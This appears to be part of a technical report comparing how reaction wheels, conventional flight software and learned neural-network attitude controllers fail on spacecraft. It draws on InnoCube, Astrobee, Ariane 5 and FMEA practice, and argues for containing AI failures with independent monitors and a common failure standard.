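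That left 203 papers. The reviewers gave each a single category for the setting in which its authors had tested the component.

| Primary test setting | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| In orbit | 3 | 1.5% |
| Physical testbed | 4 | 2.0% |
| Real hardware in a loop with a simulated spacecraft | 5 | 2.5% |
| Flight processor or flight software | 2 | 1.0% |
| Many randomised simulations, or conditions outside training | 52 | 25.6% |
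| High-fidelity simulation | 6 | 3.0% |
| Simplified or unspecified simulation, and other cases | 131 | 64.5% |

The last three rows hold 93 per cent of the papers, and Lu and colleagues conclude that the evidence comes mostly from simulation. The three papers in the top row describe only two flights, because two of them cover the same Astrobee experiment.

Each paper appears only in the first row that applies to it, so a study that ran thousands of randomised trials in a detailed simulator is listed under randomised simulation. The figure of six therefore understates how many studies used a high-fidelity simulator. The 131 papers in the bottom row include some that used simple simulators and others that did not describe their simulators well enough to classify, so the row is not a count of crude studies.

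Even the upper rows contain less flight-like evidence than they seem to. The row for processors and flight software includes the work on OPS-SAT, where the learned algorithm did not run in orbit. Elsewhere in the review, Jin and colleagues moved eight simulated spacecraft on air bearings, but the vehicles followed paths calculated in advance and did not run the trained policy. Muñoz and colleagues ran an attitude policy on an embedded processor, but it controlled a simulated satellite. These experiments are useful, but none of them tested closed-loop learned control on a real spacecraft in space.

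The census also omits a flight in which the Air Force Research Laboratory's network ran on board and used flight measurements to choose where the satellite pointed. This meets the review's definition of a test in orbit. Hobbs and colleagues published the data in October 2026, the last month the search covered, which probably explains the omission. Also missing are work that companies and armed forces have not made public and components trained by other methods, such as image classifiers that learned from labelled examples.

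The 93 per cent figure is perhaps less discouraging than it looks. A simulation study needs a computer and a few months, whereas a flight needs a satellite whose owner will lend it. Most papers on conventional spacecraft control probably end in simulation too, and without a matching count for them, the figure is little help in judging whether learned control is unusually immature. It is more discouraging that there have been only three flight demonstrations, all brief, even counting the Air Force one. The reviewed studies had not gone beyond simulation for the larger jobs that might one day save operators the most work, such as planning and scheduling a whole mission.

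### Fleets, budgets and delay

Operators nevertheless have reasons to want more decisions made on board, one of which is the number of satellites. Gough (2026), in *The ESO is Deeply Concerned About Space Data Centers*, reports that US regulators have approved SpaceX's Starmind system, which calls for another million satellites in low Earth orbit. SpaceX may never build most of them, but much smaller fleets are already too large to control manually. Halliwell (2026), in *AI is ready to run spacecraft*, argues for AI on the basis of this difficulty.

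Growing fleets need automation, but it doesn't have to be learned. Starlink's manoeuvres show that a written rule can serve thousands of satellites, and extending it to more of them takes almost no extra work. Learned components have a better case where the number of possible choices grows very rapidly, such as when deciding which of many requested pictures a satellite should take. In simulations described by Lu and colleagues, Stephenson and colleagues' trained scheduler needed about 10 milliseconds per decision. When requests were dense and evenly spread, it collected more reward than the best schedule a conventional optimiser had found in an hour.

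The trained scheduler's total was about 80 per cent of an upper bound calculated by the optimiser, which may be higher than any real schedule can reach. When the requests clustered around cities, the best trained scheduler achieved 68 per cent. The scheduler is fast and good enough to be interesting, but its results depend on where customers want pictures.

The cost of operations is another pressure. NASA's science directorate spent $2.4 billion on mission operations during the 2010s, according to Stahl, who calculates that a 15 per cent saving would have come to $360 million, enough to pay for DART. The 15 per cent is an illustration, not a forecast. Replacing an attitude controller would contribute little to such a saving, because a PD law already runs all day unattended. Operations teams spend their time on planning, checking and dealing with faults. Specialists draw up detailed schedules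 for the Mars rovers almost daily, and in a test at a Mars-like site, a rover whose software did more of the planning finished a science campaign 80 per cent faster. Smaller operations teams would therefore mainly need help choosing tasks and diagnosing faults, whereas the two best-documented flights tested networks that command actuators.

More funding cannot shorten the time a signal takes to reach a distant spacecraft. Stahl gives about an hour for a signal's round trip between Earth and a moon such as Europa or Enceladus. That is roughly right for Europa when Jupiter is closest, but the round trip to Enceladus, which orbits Saturn, takes more than two hours. A lander about to tip over cannot wait that long for instructions. The radio link also carries too little data. One instrument on a Europa lander might collect 40 times more data in a minute than the mission could send home in its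 lifetime, so the choice of what to keep has to be made on board. Closer to Earth, NASA's *AstroNav* cites congested communication networks as a reason for spacecraft to navigate by themselves, and the agency plans to test that instrument in lunar orbit on a mission due for launch in late 2027.

Conventional software can also handle much of spacecraft navigation. NASA has tested a program called autoNGC aboard its small CAPSTONE spacecraft at the Moon. The program is designed to let a spacecraft find its position, predict its course and plan its route without help from the ground. Orbits follow well-known equations, and engineers have decades of experience combining them with measurements. A neural network is more useful for tasks nobody can write equations for, such as recognising cloud or judging whether an unfamiliar patch of ice will bear a lander's weight.

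### Whether AI can fly alone

Several writers looking at the same prospects in 2026 advised caution. Tremper (2026), in the July *Science News* article *AI is not ready to fly solo in space*, argues that today's AI is not intelligent enough to find its way through the unknown and keep passengers safe, as AI does in science fiction. Tremper's version for younger readers, *AI ... in space!* (2026), calls it "too finicky and prone to mistakes" to run a whole ship. Camp (2026), introducing the July article to investors in *Space tech*, adds that AI models cope badly with unprecedented events, which are frequent in space, where a miscalculation can lead to deaths or the loss of the whole spacecraft. Camp wants the software to do the heavy calculation and human experts on the ground to make the final decisions.

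This verdict concerns AI in charge of a ship and its crew, a much bigger job than any of the learned controllers had. InnoCube's network, for example, only had to stop a small satellite at the right angle. The worry about unfamiliar events still applies, since a trained policy can perform badly outside the conditions it was trained in. Hand-written software has a similar weakness, because every set of rules eventually meets a situation its designers did not foresee, which is why spacecraft have a safe mode.

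Keeping people as the final decision-makers is good advice for a decision that can wait, such as moving to a new orbit next week, but it can't apply to a control loop that runs every second or to the last minutes before a landing on Europa. In those cases, people have to decide beforehand what the software may do and when something else should take over. Brown (2026), in *AI will not pilot future spacecraft like a human captain*, takes a position between the enthusiasts and the sceptics, and sees a practical role for AI in choosing routes, spotting hazards and keeping a mission working while Earth is out of reach.

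AstroForge, a Californian start-up that hopes to mine asteroids, plans to go further with Autonomy-1, a spacecraft it intends to launch in 2027. *Asteroid-mining company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027* (Wall, 2026) quotes the company's promise that the spacecraft will complete its mission after separation from the rocket "without a single command from the ground". It will orbit the Earth and send back telemetry and scientific data, so engineers can follow what it does.

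Solo, the software in charge, will first fly in shadow mode on DeepSpace-2, an asteroid mission due for launch in late 2026, according to Футуро's *Компанія з видобутку копалин на астероїдах*, a Ukrainian translation of Wall's article. There it will process the spacecraft's data and make decisions, but the spacecraft will not carry them out. On Autonomy-1 it will have authority over the spacecraft's functions, including a scientific instrument that NASA developed.

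It is unclear whether Solo is a learned system. AstroForge's chief executive, Matt Gialich, describes it as an intelligent system that coordinates the spacecraft's onboard functions and runs on top of the company's existing flight software, which is deterministic and based on physical models. The contrast with deterministic software suggests a trained model, but the description includes nothing about how the company built Solo or whether it trained any part of it. In October 2025, before announcing Solo, AstroForge described flight computers that handle guidance, navigation, control and propulsion, with one switched on and the other kept as a cold spare. If Solo sits above these systems and decides what the spacecraft does next, it belongs with the components that choose tasks, and the conventional software still moves the spacecraft.

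Operating without commands is a poor measure of a spacecraft's intelligence. Sputnik 1 had no command receiver and completed its mission in 1957 by transmitting until its batteries ran out. How Autonomy-1 responds when something breaks will be a more interesting test. AstroForge has had failures before. Its first spacecraft, launched in 2023, never demonstrated its refining technology in orbit, and the company lost the second, Odin, in 2025 after communication problems on the way to an asteroid.

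## How hardware fails and how learned controllers fail

Before launch, engineers work out how most of a spacecraft's hardware can break, how likely each failure is and what would happen next. They can do only part of this for a learned controller, because its failures have different causes.

### What engineers know about a reaction wheel

InnoCube's network commanded three reaction wheels. Wear in such wheels has cut several missions short. A wheel consists mainly of a heavy rotor, the bearings it turns on, an electric motor and control electronics (Rinard, Chapman and Ringler, 2011, *Reaction Wheel Supplier Survey*). Each part has its own failure modes, which NASA defines as the particular ways an item fails to perform its function. In the bearings, a film of lubricant keeps the metal balls off the metal rings only while the wheel turns fast enough, so long periods at low speed shorten the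 wheel's life. A motor winding can break, so some motors have a spare set of windings.

Engineers describe how often a part fails with a failure rate, λ. If λ stays constant, the probability that the part still works after time t, called its reliability, is

R(t) = e^(−λt)

A wheel with a 95 per cent chance of surviving a five-year mission has a λ of about 0.01 per year, or 1.2 failures per million hours. Its average lifetime, 1/λ, is 97 years, which is longer than a bearing can be expected to last. The formula assumes that faults occur at random, so a wheel in its fourth year is no more likely to fail than a new one. This assumption suits electronics in mid-life much better than bearings, which wear out.

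Hardware failure rates come from tests, past flights and handbooks. *Space Vehicle Failure Modes, Effects, and Criticality Analysis (FMECA) Guide* (Duphily, 2009) sorts failure probabilities into bands, from "extremely remote" (below 1 in 100,000) to "probable" (above 1 in 100). A reaction wheel with a 5 per cent chance of failing falls in the top band, so the spacecraft's designers need a plan for losing it.

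Spacecraft also need margin, the gap between what a part can withstand and what the mission requires. Leitner's slides from NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, *Some not-so-intuitive lessons from key on-orbit failures and anomalies since 2005*, describe a high-voltage component with less margin than its rating implied. It was rated for 8,000 volts and worked at up to about 7,000 on NASA's MMS satellites, but above about 3,000 volts the slightest flaw in material or workmanship could ruin it. The MMS designers expected failures and built circuits that could tolerate several. Testing can also use up margin. Before the Argentine satellite SAC-D flew, engineers subjected its power converters to 3,000 g, six times the limit on the data sheet. The converters passed, but the test shortened their lives, and four years after launch none of them worked.

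Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) collects this knowledge. Under the European standard, ECSS's *Failure modes, effects (and criticality) analysis (FMEA/FMECA)* (2009), engineers list every failure mode of each item and assume that it happens alone. For each failure mode, they identify its worst consequence, how it can be detected and what already guards against it. They grade severity from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor) and add a suffix: R if the consequence follows only once the redundant items have failed too, or SP if one failure is enough. The example lines below are for a spacecraft that has four wheels and needs three.

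| Failure mode | Possible cause | Effect | Sign | Response | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bearing friction rises until the wheel stops | Loss of lubricant film | Weak torque, then none | Motor draws more current at the same speed | Avoid low speeds; use the other three wheels | 2R |
| Motor winding breaks | Failed connection | Weak, uneven torque | No current in one winding | Switch to spare winding | 2R |
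| Speed sensor reads wrongly | Electronic fault | Poor pointing | Reading disagrees with the spacecraft's motion | Ignore the sensor or stop the wheel | 3R |
| Motor sticks at full torque | Short circuit in the drive | Spacecraft spins up | Rotation rate passes a limit | Cut power to the wheel | 2R |

InnoCube has no spare wheel, so most of these lines would be marked SP for it. The last would also leave little time to respond, because a wheel at full torque accelerates InnoCube about its long axis by more than 11 degrees per second every second. The satellite would pass 20 degrees per second in under two seconds, or two cycles of its control loop.

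An FMEA helps only if engineers do it early enough to change the design. Duphily's guide exists because American programmes were not using the method effectively and kept discovering critical failures during final testing or in orbit.

### What a fourth wheel buys

Suppose that each wheel has a 0.95 chance of surviving the mission and that the spacecraft needs three. If it carries only three, all of them must survive:

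0.95³ = 0.857

With a fourth wheel, mounted so that any three can turn the craft in every direction, the mission can continue if all four survive or if exactly one fails:

0.95⁴ + 4 × 0.95³ × 0.05 = 0.986

The extra wheel cuts the risk of losing full control from 14 per cent to 1.4 per cent. To get the same result from three wheels, a manufacturer would have to make each one about ten times less likely to fail.

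The multiplication is valid only if wheel failures are independent, meaning that the failure of one wheel makes the failure of another no more likely. In practice, they are not always independent. NASA's Kepler telescope had four wheels and needed three for precise pointing. It lost one in 2012 and another in 2013, which ended its original mission. Leitner lists failures in the same family of wheels on four other spacecraft: FUSE, TIMED, Hayabusa and Dawn. Hackaday's *Do Space Probes Fail Because of Space Weather* (2018) discusses one possible shared cause, electric arcs in the bearings during solar storms. If that is right, a single storm can damage every wheel on board.

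Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and they can allow for it in the calculation. If each wheel's chance of survival is still 0.95, but 2 of the 5 percentage points of risk come from something that disables all the wheels together, the chance that at least three of four survive falls from 0.986 to 0.975. Adding more wheels of the same kind can never raise it above 0.98.

According to Leitner, a manufacturing flaw in one type of ceramic capacitor caused failures or serious anomalies on six spacecraft, even though the capacitors met the strictest military specification. The tests in that specification could not detect the flaw. Still, unlike copies of a program, most individual wheels and capacitors differ slightly in how they were made and how they age, so a spare has some chance of outliving the original.

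### Ariane 5 and the identical backup

Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996 and broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. Two inertial reference units with identical hardware and software measured its attitude and movement. One was active, and the other ran alongside as a backup.

The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the accident to software in the rocket's active and backup inertial reference units, which converted a number related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit format that cannot hold a value above 32,767. The software came from Ariane 4, which gained horizontal speed more slowly. On Ariane 5 the number exceeded the limit, and the backup unit declared a failure and shut down its processor. The active unit did the same one data cycle (72 milliseconds) later. It then sent out a diagnostic pattern, which the main computer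 treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to their limits, and the rocket turned so sharply that aerodynamic forces tore it apart.

Nothing in either unit had broken. The shutdown was by design, and it would have been a sensible response to a random hardware fault. If each unit had an independent 1 per cent chance of such a fault during a launch, both would fail in only one launch in 10,000. But the trajectory that caused the error in one unit was certain to cause the same error in the other.

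The calculation that failed was needed only before lift-off, when it helped to align the unit. It kept running during the flight because of a feature that let Ariane 4 restart its countdown after a late hold. Engineers had identified seven variables that might overflow and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected, partly to limit the processor's workload, after reasoning that each was physically limited or had a large safety margin. The Board found no sign that anyone had checked this reasoning against Ariane 5's trajectory. A ground test with that trajectory would have exposed the error.

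This was a systematic failure, meaning that it came from a design flaw and would recur whenever the same conditions did. A systematic failure can still have a probability, which is the chance that a mission meets those conditions. That chance is the same for ten copies of a program as for one, so the calculation for the fourth wheel does not apply.

Leveson's *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* compares five accidents, including that of Ariane 5. In all of them, the software did something wrong rather than failing to run, and in most cases the components met their specifications. NASA's Mars Polar Lander is the clearest example, although investigators could establish only the most likely cause. Its legs probably jolted the touchdown sensors as they unfolded. Engineers knew that this could happen, but the software requirements did not mention it. The software treated the signal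 as a landing and stopped the engines 40 metres up, as a second computer running the same program would also have done.

Leveson argues that failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) is not very effective for software, because engineers developed it for hardware that wears out at random, whereas all software errors are design errors. Under the ECSS standard, engineers therefore analyse software only by function. They can examine what happens if the attitude controller commands the wrong torque, but the method does not identify the conditions that would cause this or provide a failure rate.

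Wrong output is also harder to notice than silence. A timer can detect a silent computer, but detecting a wrong command requires a person or another component to have some estimate of the right one. Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* covers 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023, nine-tenths of them in aerospace. In 85 per cent the software gave wrong output, and in the rest it stopped or lagged badly. The first figure is probably too high for software failures in general, since a computer that goes silent and hands over smoothly to its backup is seldom recorded as a historical incident. Restarting the software would have fixed the problem in only 4 of the 55 incidents. In 40 per cent the fault was missing code, often for situations that nobody had foreseen.

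Writing the program twice only partly protects against software errors. In an experiment by Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, which Prokop cites, programs written from the same specification failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. According to the aviation software standard that NASA (2022) quotes in its training material, dissimilar versions avoid only "some sources of common errors". NASA advises designers to keep a backup simpler than the main program and, above all, to give it different requirements and tests.

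### Five causes of failure in a learned controller

A learned controller is software too, so it can fail in all these ways. It can also fail because of how it was trained. Flight conditions may fall outside the training range, the simulator may be wrong, or the reward may omit a requirement. An actuator may develop a fault that the simulator did not include. Radiation may also alter the network's stored weights.

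A network returns an answer for any input, including one unlike anything in its training, and nothing in the output shows that the input was unfamiliar. The network may still perform well on such inputs. Stewart and colleagues trained the policy that later flew on Astrobee with changes in the robot's mass of at most 1.5 kilograms. When they changed the mass by up to 9 kilograms in either direction in simulation, the policy's success rate fell only from 92 to 89 per cent. But that average covers robots with anything from almost no mass to twice the normal mass, so an engineer cannot tell from it which masses caused the failures. A policy can also fail within its training range, as did the one that reached fewer than 10 per cent of its goals after training on the same range of goals.

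#### Errors in the simulator

InnoCube's simulator did not model the satellite's reaction wheels accurately. The wheels are hard to control below about 350 revolutions per minute because the satellite's estimate of their speed is unreliable there, and the magnetorquer network that would have kept them out of that range was not flown. On 15 December 2025, one wheel's measured speed suddenly jumped by about 185 revolutions per minute. The satellite's attitude did not change, so the jump was a measurement error. The simulator included no such jumps, which were a bigger hazard for the attitude control network than for the PD law because 15 of the network's 39 inputs depend on measured wheel speeds, while the PD law does not use them.

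InnoCube's residual magnetic dipole, the magnetism left when the magnetorquers are off, was also larger than its designers had expected. Djebko and colleagues estimated it at about 0.46 ampere square metres, which produces a torque of up to 0.02 millinewton-metres in a typical field of 40 microteslas. A wheel can exert a hundred times as much torque, but countering a steady torque of this size about the long axis would take that axis's wheel from rest to its maximum permitted speed in about four minutes.

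The team used magnetorquers to cancel most of the dipole and trained the flight agent with cancellation errors of up to 25 per cent. It had expected to run both sets of magnetorquers but, for safety reasons, abandoned the software update this required. One set can produce about 0.35 ampere square metres per axis, which leaves roughly 24 per cent of the dipole uncancelled on the worst axis, just within the training range.

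The network still completed every turn in the two test lists to within one degree, by the satellite's own measurements. Its training had evidently prepared it for some unexpected behaviour. The team could have added the wheels' real behaviour to the simulator and retrained the network, but chose not to because it wanted to see whether the network would work anyway. That made for a good experiment, but an operational mission would have little reason to leave a known fault out of the simulator.

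#### A requirement missing from the reward

Before the first test in orbit, new safety rules limited InnoCube's rotation to 20 degrees per second about each axis. Faster rotation could strain its flexible antenna rods, disrupt communication and reduce solar power. The network had trained without any limit on rotation speed. Its reward deducted points for rotation, but training with such a deduction will still favour a fast turn whenever arriving sooner gains more points than the speed loses.

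An onboard monitor would have switched the network off if the spacecraft had rotated faster than 20 degrees per second. This never happened, but the team recognised that it might on a long turn, so they penalised fast rotation more heavily in the final training. The heavier penalty makes fast turns less likely but does not rule them out.

An engineer could have checked the PD law against the new limit on paper. InnoCube's version of the law commands its largest torque, 0.004 newton-metres, when the satellite is half a turn from its target. At that angle, its friction term is 0.030 newton-metres for each radian per second, so the two cancel at 0.13 radians per second. In the idealised case, a turn about one axis that starts from rest can therefore not exceed about 8 degrees per second. No comparable calculation exists for the network's 11,000 parameters, although researchers are developing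 methods that can prove some limits.

#### Actuator faults and flipped bits

The simulated wheels always responded to commands, but the real ones could be unresponsive for up to about 20 seconds after power-on, with a different delay for each wheel. In a turn on 13 December, the three wheels started responding one after another, and the satellite still settled in 58 seconds. On 8 December, one wheel twice failed to respond for several seconds and then jumped in speed, and the satellite took 132 seconds to settle. In both cases the network recovered once the wheels were responding again. The published flight results do not cover permanent actuator failure, which a spare wheel is meant to protect against.

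Some conventional controllers estimate such faults explicitly. *Real-Time Testing of Satellite Attitude Control* (Sakal, Nehma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test bench with real motors for an adaptive controller that estimates the health of the wheels. Operators can act on such an estimate. InnoCube's network receives enough information to respond to a failed wheel, but it outputs only torques, so operators have to find the fault some other way.

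Radiation can change a network after its designers have finished it. A charged particle passing through a memory chip can flip a stored bit. In 2010 one flipped bit in a computer on Voyager 2 garbled the probe's scientific data until engineers reset it. That computer ran conventional software. Djebko and colleagues report no such event on InnoCube, but their network file has about 840,000 bits that radiation could flip.

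The damage from a bit flip depends on which bit changes. If a weight of 0.1 is stored in the common 32-bit number format, flipping its least significant bit changes it by less than one part in ten million, which is too little to notice. Flipping the top bit of its exponent turns it into about 3 × 10³⁷. Limits on the wheels would still cap the resulting command, but the command might be unrelated to where the satellite was pointing.

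Flipped bits are the easiest of these failures to handle. Software can check the weights against a checksum, a short number calculated from the original file, and reload them from a spare copy if the two don't match. Radiation is very unlikely to flip the same bit in both copies.

Investigators cannot always tell which of these causes was at work. Chapin and colleagues suspect that a position error caused Astrobee's failed docking, but an unfamiliar input or an effect missing from the simulator could also explain it. The Ariane investigators recovered both units, read their memories and found that the conversion was responsible. They had far more time and money than a team with seven minutes on the space station, but they were also examining conventional code, where the fault can lie in a single line, rather than a learned controller.

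### Hardware, software and networks compared

Apart from hardware faults such as flipped bits, a learned controller fails much as conventional software does. Two computers that run the same frozen network on the same inputs will issue the same wrong command. A second network trained from a different random start will have different weights, but if both networks learn in the same simulator from the same reward, they are likely to make the same mistakes. Neither would have trained with InnoCube's real wheels, for example. The programs in Brilliant, Knight and Leveson's experiment had a similar weakness because they shared a specification.

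Learned controllers are harder to inspect and repair than conventional software. In 1999 a wrong constant in a data file for a Centaur upper stage left a Milstar military satellite in a useless orbit. The constant was part of a roll-rate filter and made the measured rate zero. An engineer who knew the filter could have recognised the error, and some engineers noticed its effects before launch. Engineers can't check a single weight in InnoCube's network in the same way, because it has no known correct value. Correcting the Centaur constant would have affected one filter, but retraining a network to correct one behaviour can change others, so engineers have to test the whole controller again.

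FMEA is still useful for working out the effects of a learned controller's failure. The InnoCube team used it to identify dangerous outcomes, including a malfunctioning controller that spins the satellite too fast and wheels that release their stored momentum when they lose power. Excessive spin would be equally dangerous whether a faulty PD law or a faulty network caused it. The team could therefore plan for it without knowing how the network might go wrong, but they could not use the analysis to estimate how often the network would fail.

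| | Hardware part | Conventional software | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual cause | Wear, random faults, flaws in manufacture | Design errors and missing requirements | Gaps in the training range, simulator or reward, as well as ordinary software errors |
| Predictability | Good across many similar units, poor for the date on which one unit fails | No general failure rate, but engineers can trace conditions through the code | No general failure rate, and engineers have to find most of the conditions by testing |
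| Detectability | Often good, through current, temperature or speed | Good if the program stops, poor if it gives wrong output | Often poor, because the network returns a command for any input |
| Value of duplication | High if the units fail independently | Low for identical copies, better for dissimilar programs | Low for identical or similarly trained networks, high against flipped bits |

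## The argument for one standard of failure behaviour

Faults as different as a worn bearing and a badly trained network can both leave a spacecraft spinning with its solar panels turned away from the Sun. Some engineers conclude that designers should hold bearings and networks to the same standard. Whether they are right depends largely on what "the same standard" means.

### Who makes the argument

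Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), two specialists in safety-critical software, write in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* that the principles of dependable engineering apply to AI just as they do to conventional systems. They object that attention has moved from the "safe use of AI" to "safe AI". On a spacecraft, making a network safe would mean finding and removing its faults, while using it safely means building the rest of the spacecraft so that those faults do little harm.

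Christian Agrell directs the AI research programme at DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial equipment. In Digi.no's *Vi må bygge systemer som tåler at KI feiler* (2026) ("We must build systems that tolerate AI failing"), Agrell argues that nobody can wait for AI to become flawless or fully predictable. An autonomous ship may misread its surroundings and choose a course that makes a collision more likely, so the rest of the system has to detect the error and intervene in time.

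Others have asked for parts of the same thing, though none of their statements binds satellite designers. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) calls for considerable work to make the whole system fail-safe where a failure would have especially serious consequences. According to Brookings' *AI drives new opportunities and risks in space* (2026), the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs recommends risk-based safety assessments by companies and "robust safeguards" on deep-space missions, where people cannot intervene in real time. In *Robust Testing and Simulation Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence Systems in Spacecraft Operations*, Anderson and Simske (2025) want AI on crewed spacecraft to be highly dependable in high-risk conditions and want people to be able to override it at all times.

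Martin Halliwell's op-ed of August 2026 concerns the kind of system that a single standard of failure behaviour would cover, but he does not argue for one. Halliwell was chief technology officer of the satellite operator SES from 2011 to 2019. He is now a partner at NewSpace Capital, a private equity firm that invests in growing space companies, so he has a financial interest in the growth of the satellite business. Space.com's author page, *Martin Halliwell*, lists the op-ed under the headline "AI is ready to run spacecraft", with a question about whether the industry will "let it happen". On 7 August the site replaced the text with a significantly revised version, *How AI is changing spacecraft and satellite operations*. In it, Halliwell sets no standard for how AI should fail. He writes that AI does not replace human oversight, because people decide the rules, look into anything unusual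 and can intervene.

That reassurance applies only to slow failures. Halliwell acknowledges that a human response can take hours. That may be soon enough for a satellite whose scheduler is draining its batteries, but not for one being spun up by a reaction wheel at full torque.

### The argument in four steps

None of these authors sets out the whole argument for spacecraft, but their statements fit together as follows.

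1. A learned controller that commands a spacecraft directly can end a mission as surely as a failed part can.
2. The rigour with which engineers examine a component should depend on the consequences of its failure, whatever kind of component it is.
3. Engineers give hardware a critical role only when they know how it fails, have limited the damage and have made sure that the spacecraft can tolerate it.
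4. They should give learned components critical roles only on the same terms.

The first premise holds more strongly for some spacecraft than for others. Hobbs and colleagues list lost missions, interrupted services and collision debris among the possible results of a failure in spacecraft autonomy. They also note that attitude control is a relatively safe place to start. A satellite that points the wrong way may lose power or contact, but they consider this more manageable than the risks of controlling where it flies. Failure of the same network can therefore be critical on one spacecraft and nearly harmless on another. This is a good reason for authors to state, as Lu and colleagues request, how much authority a policy had, what supervised it and when operators intervened.

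The second premise needs a qualification, because two components whose failures would be equally bad may need very different amounts of testing. The consequences of failure determine how sure engineers have to be of a component, but the amount of testing needed to become that sure depends on what they already know. Engineers have decades of flight experience with reaction wheels, whereas the naval team had seven minutes with its network on Astrobee. A learned controller will therefore usually need more testing than a reaction wheel, even under the same standard.

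The third premise describes good practice, with an important exception. No spacecraft carries a spare main structure or a second wall around its propellant tank. Engineers accept such parts without a backup because they build them stronger than necessary and test them beyond the expected load. This works because strength is predictable, so a tank that holds at twice its working pressure will almost certainly hold at its working pressure.

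Unlike a tank, a network can't easily qualify for this exception, because one that copes with a 15 per cent error in the moment of inertia may still fail at 7 per cent. InnoCube's designers trained theirs with errors six times larger than any change in their own estimates, which resembles a safety margin but doesn't rule out such a failure. Until engineers can rule it out, a learned controller in a critical role needs something else on board that can stop or replace it.

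### Same methods or same outcome

The fourth step could mean that engineers should put a learned controller through the procedures they use for a wheel: list its failure modes, estimate how often each occurs, and run qualification tests to show that the design meets its requirements with margin. Or it could mean that they should achieve the same result, a spacecraft that no single failure can destroy, by whatever procedure works.

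Some procedures for analysing hardware failures can also be used for neural networks. Djebko and colleagues used a hardware-style failure analysis to identify the dangerous outcomes for InnoCube, and they based their safety rules on it. Hardware failure rates do not apply to a network, because it does not wear out or break at random. If a rule required a single failure rate for the network, developers would probably invent one.

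Bloomfield and Rushby work in the dependability tradition, which requires a near-complete understanding of how critical components behave. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), they report that this is considered infeasible for machine learning. If so, a neural network cannot meet this requirement for a critical component, however well it performs in flight.

Designers can contain a failure without knowing why a neural network might go wrong. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (2026) describes an independent monitor on InnoCube that would have stopped the network, and with it all commands to the wheels, if the satellite had exceeded a limit. After a delay, the monitor would have cut power to the wheels and left the rest to an operator. It never had to act, so the flight did not test this sequence, but the team could design it without knowing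 the cause of a failure in advance. Military Embedded Systems' *Hybrid space architectures* applies the same thinking to a whole spacecraft, putting high-assurance and high-performance functions in separate domains so that local failures do not spread.

On missions without people in the loop, the spacecraft has to achieve this outcome alone. NASA's *Integrating Model-Based Systems Engineering and Fault Management to Enable Autonomous Space Missions* (2026) states that fully autonomous operations require the ability to detect and compensate for faults without human help.

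A better requirement than "no single failure" is that no single wrong command may destroy the spacecraft, whatever caused it, because a system can make a mistake without any individual component appearing to fail. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure, which a language model presents as current and a technician then follows. Mars Polar Lander was probably lost in a similar way, when its software correctly followed incomplete requirements.

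The same paper counts an AI system's behaviour as reliable when the system detects that its reasoning lacks support and refers the matter to a person. Astrobee's failed docking was a partial success by a similar measure, although the surrounding software, not the network, detected the problem and handed control back. A lander ten metres above the ground could not hand back control so easily.

### A fault list for a network

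Engineers begin a failure analysis of hardware, such as a reaction wheel, by listing the parts that might break. Critics of a common standard can fairly object that nobody can write a comparable list of a neural network's internal faults.

The reply is to list the ways the output can go wrong, since only the output reaches the wheels, and for an attitude controller that list is short.

| The command is | Effect on the satellite | How other software could notice |
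|---|---|---|
| Wrong | It turns away from its target or too fast | Pointing error or rotation rate passes a limit |
| Late | The wheels respond to a situation that has changed | The command misses its slot in the control cycle |
| Absent | The satellite drifts | A timer runs out |
| Stuck | A wheel keeps accelerating and the satellite spins up | The command stays the same while the error changes |
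| Oscillating | The satellite shakes and the wheels waste power | The torque keeps changing sign |

This list is complete only because "wrong" covers everything that the other rows leave out, and most of the difficulty is in that row. A command can be wrong without breaking any limit. If a controller pointed a satellite well but kept one wheel turning slowly for months, it could ruin the bearing's lubrication without setting off an alarm. Designers would have to anticipate that effect and limit the time a wheel spends at low speed.

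With such additions, the list is good enough for planning how the spacecraft should respond. It contains no frequencies, so it does not justify demanding the methods used for hardware.

### Missions that can afford to fail

Many space operators tolerate a good deal of failure, although Camp calls space operations a "zero-tolerance environment". Within a few days in March 2025, AstroForge all but gave up on its Odin probe, an Intuitive Machines lander tipped over on the Moon as its predecessor had done, and SpaceX lost a Starship for the second time in seven weeks (Michigan Public, 2025). NASA also sorts its missions into risk classes and sets less demanding requirements for the cheap ones. It seems unreasonable to hold a student satellite to the standard of a flagship telescope.

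The second premise does not require that, because it makes rigour depend on consequences. But an operator can accept only its own losses, and a cheap satellite that manoeuvres in a crowded orbit can hit another operator's expensive one.

Protecting a cheap spacecraft can also be fairly simple. *Learning in Orbit* (2026) describes an experiment in which a spacecraft trained an image model on board and used a model of this kind in attitude control. The builders called their design risk-tolerant, but they did not trust the AI computer with the vehicle. The flight computer controlled the AI computer's power and typically kept it on for less than an hour at a time, and the experiments ran in software containers with limited access to files. InnoCube's operators limited each experiment to 15 minutes, partly to save power. Both teams were prepared for the experiment to fail and tried to make sure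 that the satellite would survive, which they could do without knowing their network's failure rate.

### When hardware misses its own standard

Hardware often falls short of the third premise. Foust (2026), in *Learning from a satellite servicing mission's failure*, reports on Link, a spacecraft that Katalyst launched in early July 2026 to raise the orbit of NASA's Swift telescope. Within weeks, Link had lost two of its three reaction wheels. Engineers regained control using its thrusters, but on 19 August Katalyst and NASA abandoned the attempt to reach Swift. A critic might ask why a network has to do better than a wheel that is allowed to fly with that record.

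A standard can be the right one even if projects sometimes miss it. Link's failures ended its mission, but the spacecraft survived because it partly met the standard. Its thrusters work on a different principle from its wheels, so they were still available when the wheels were not.

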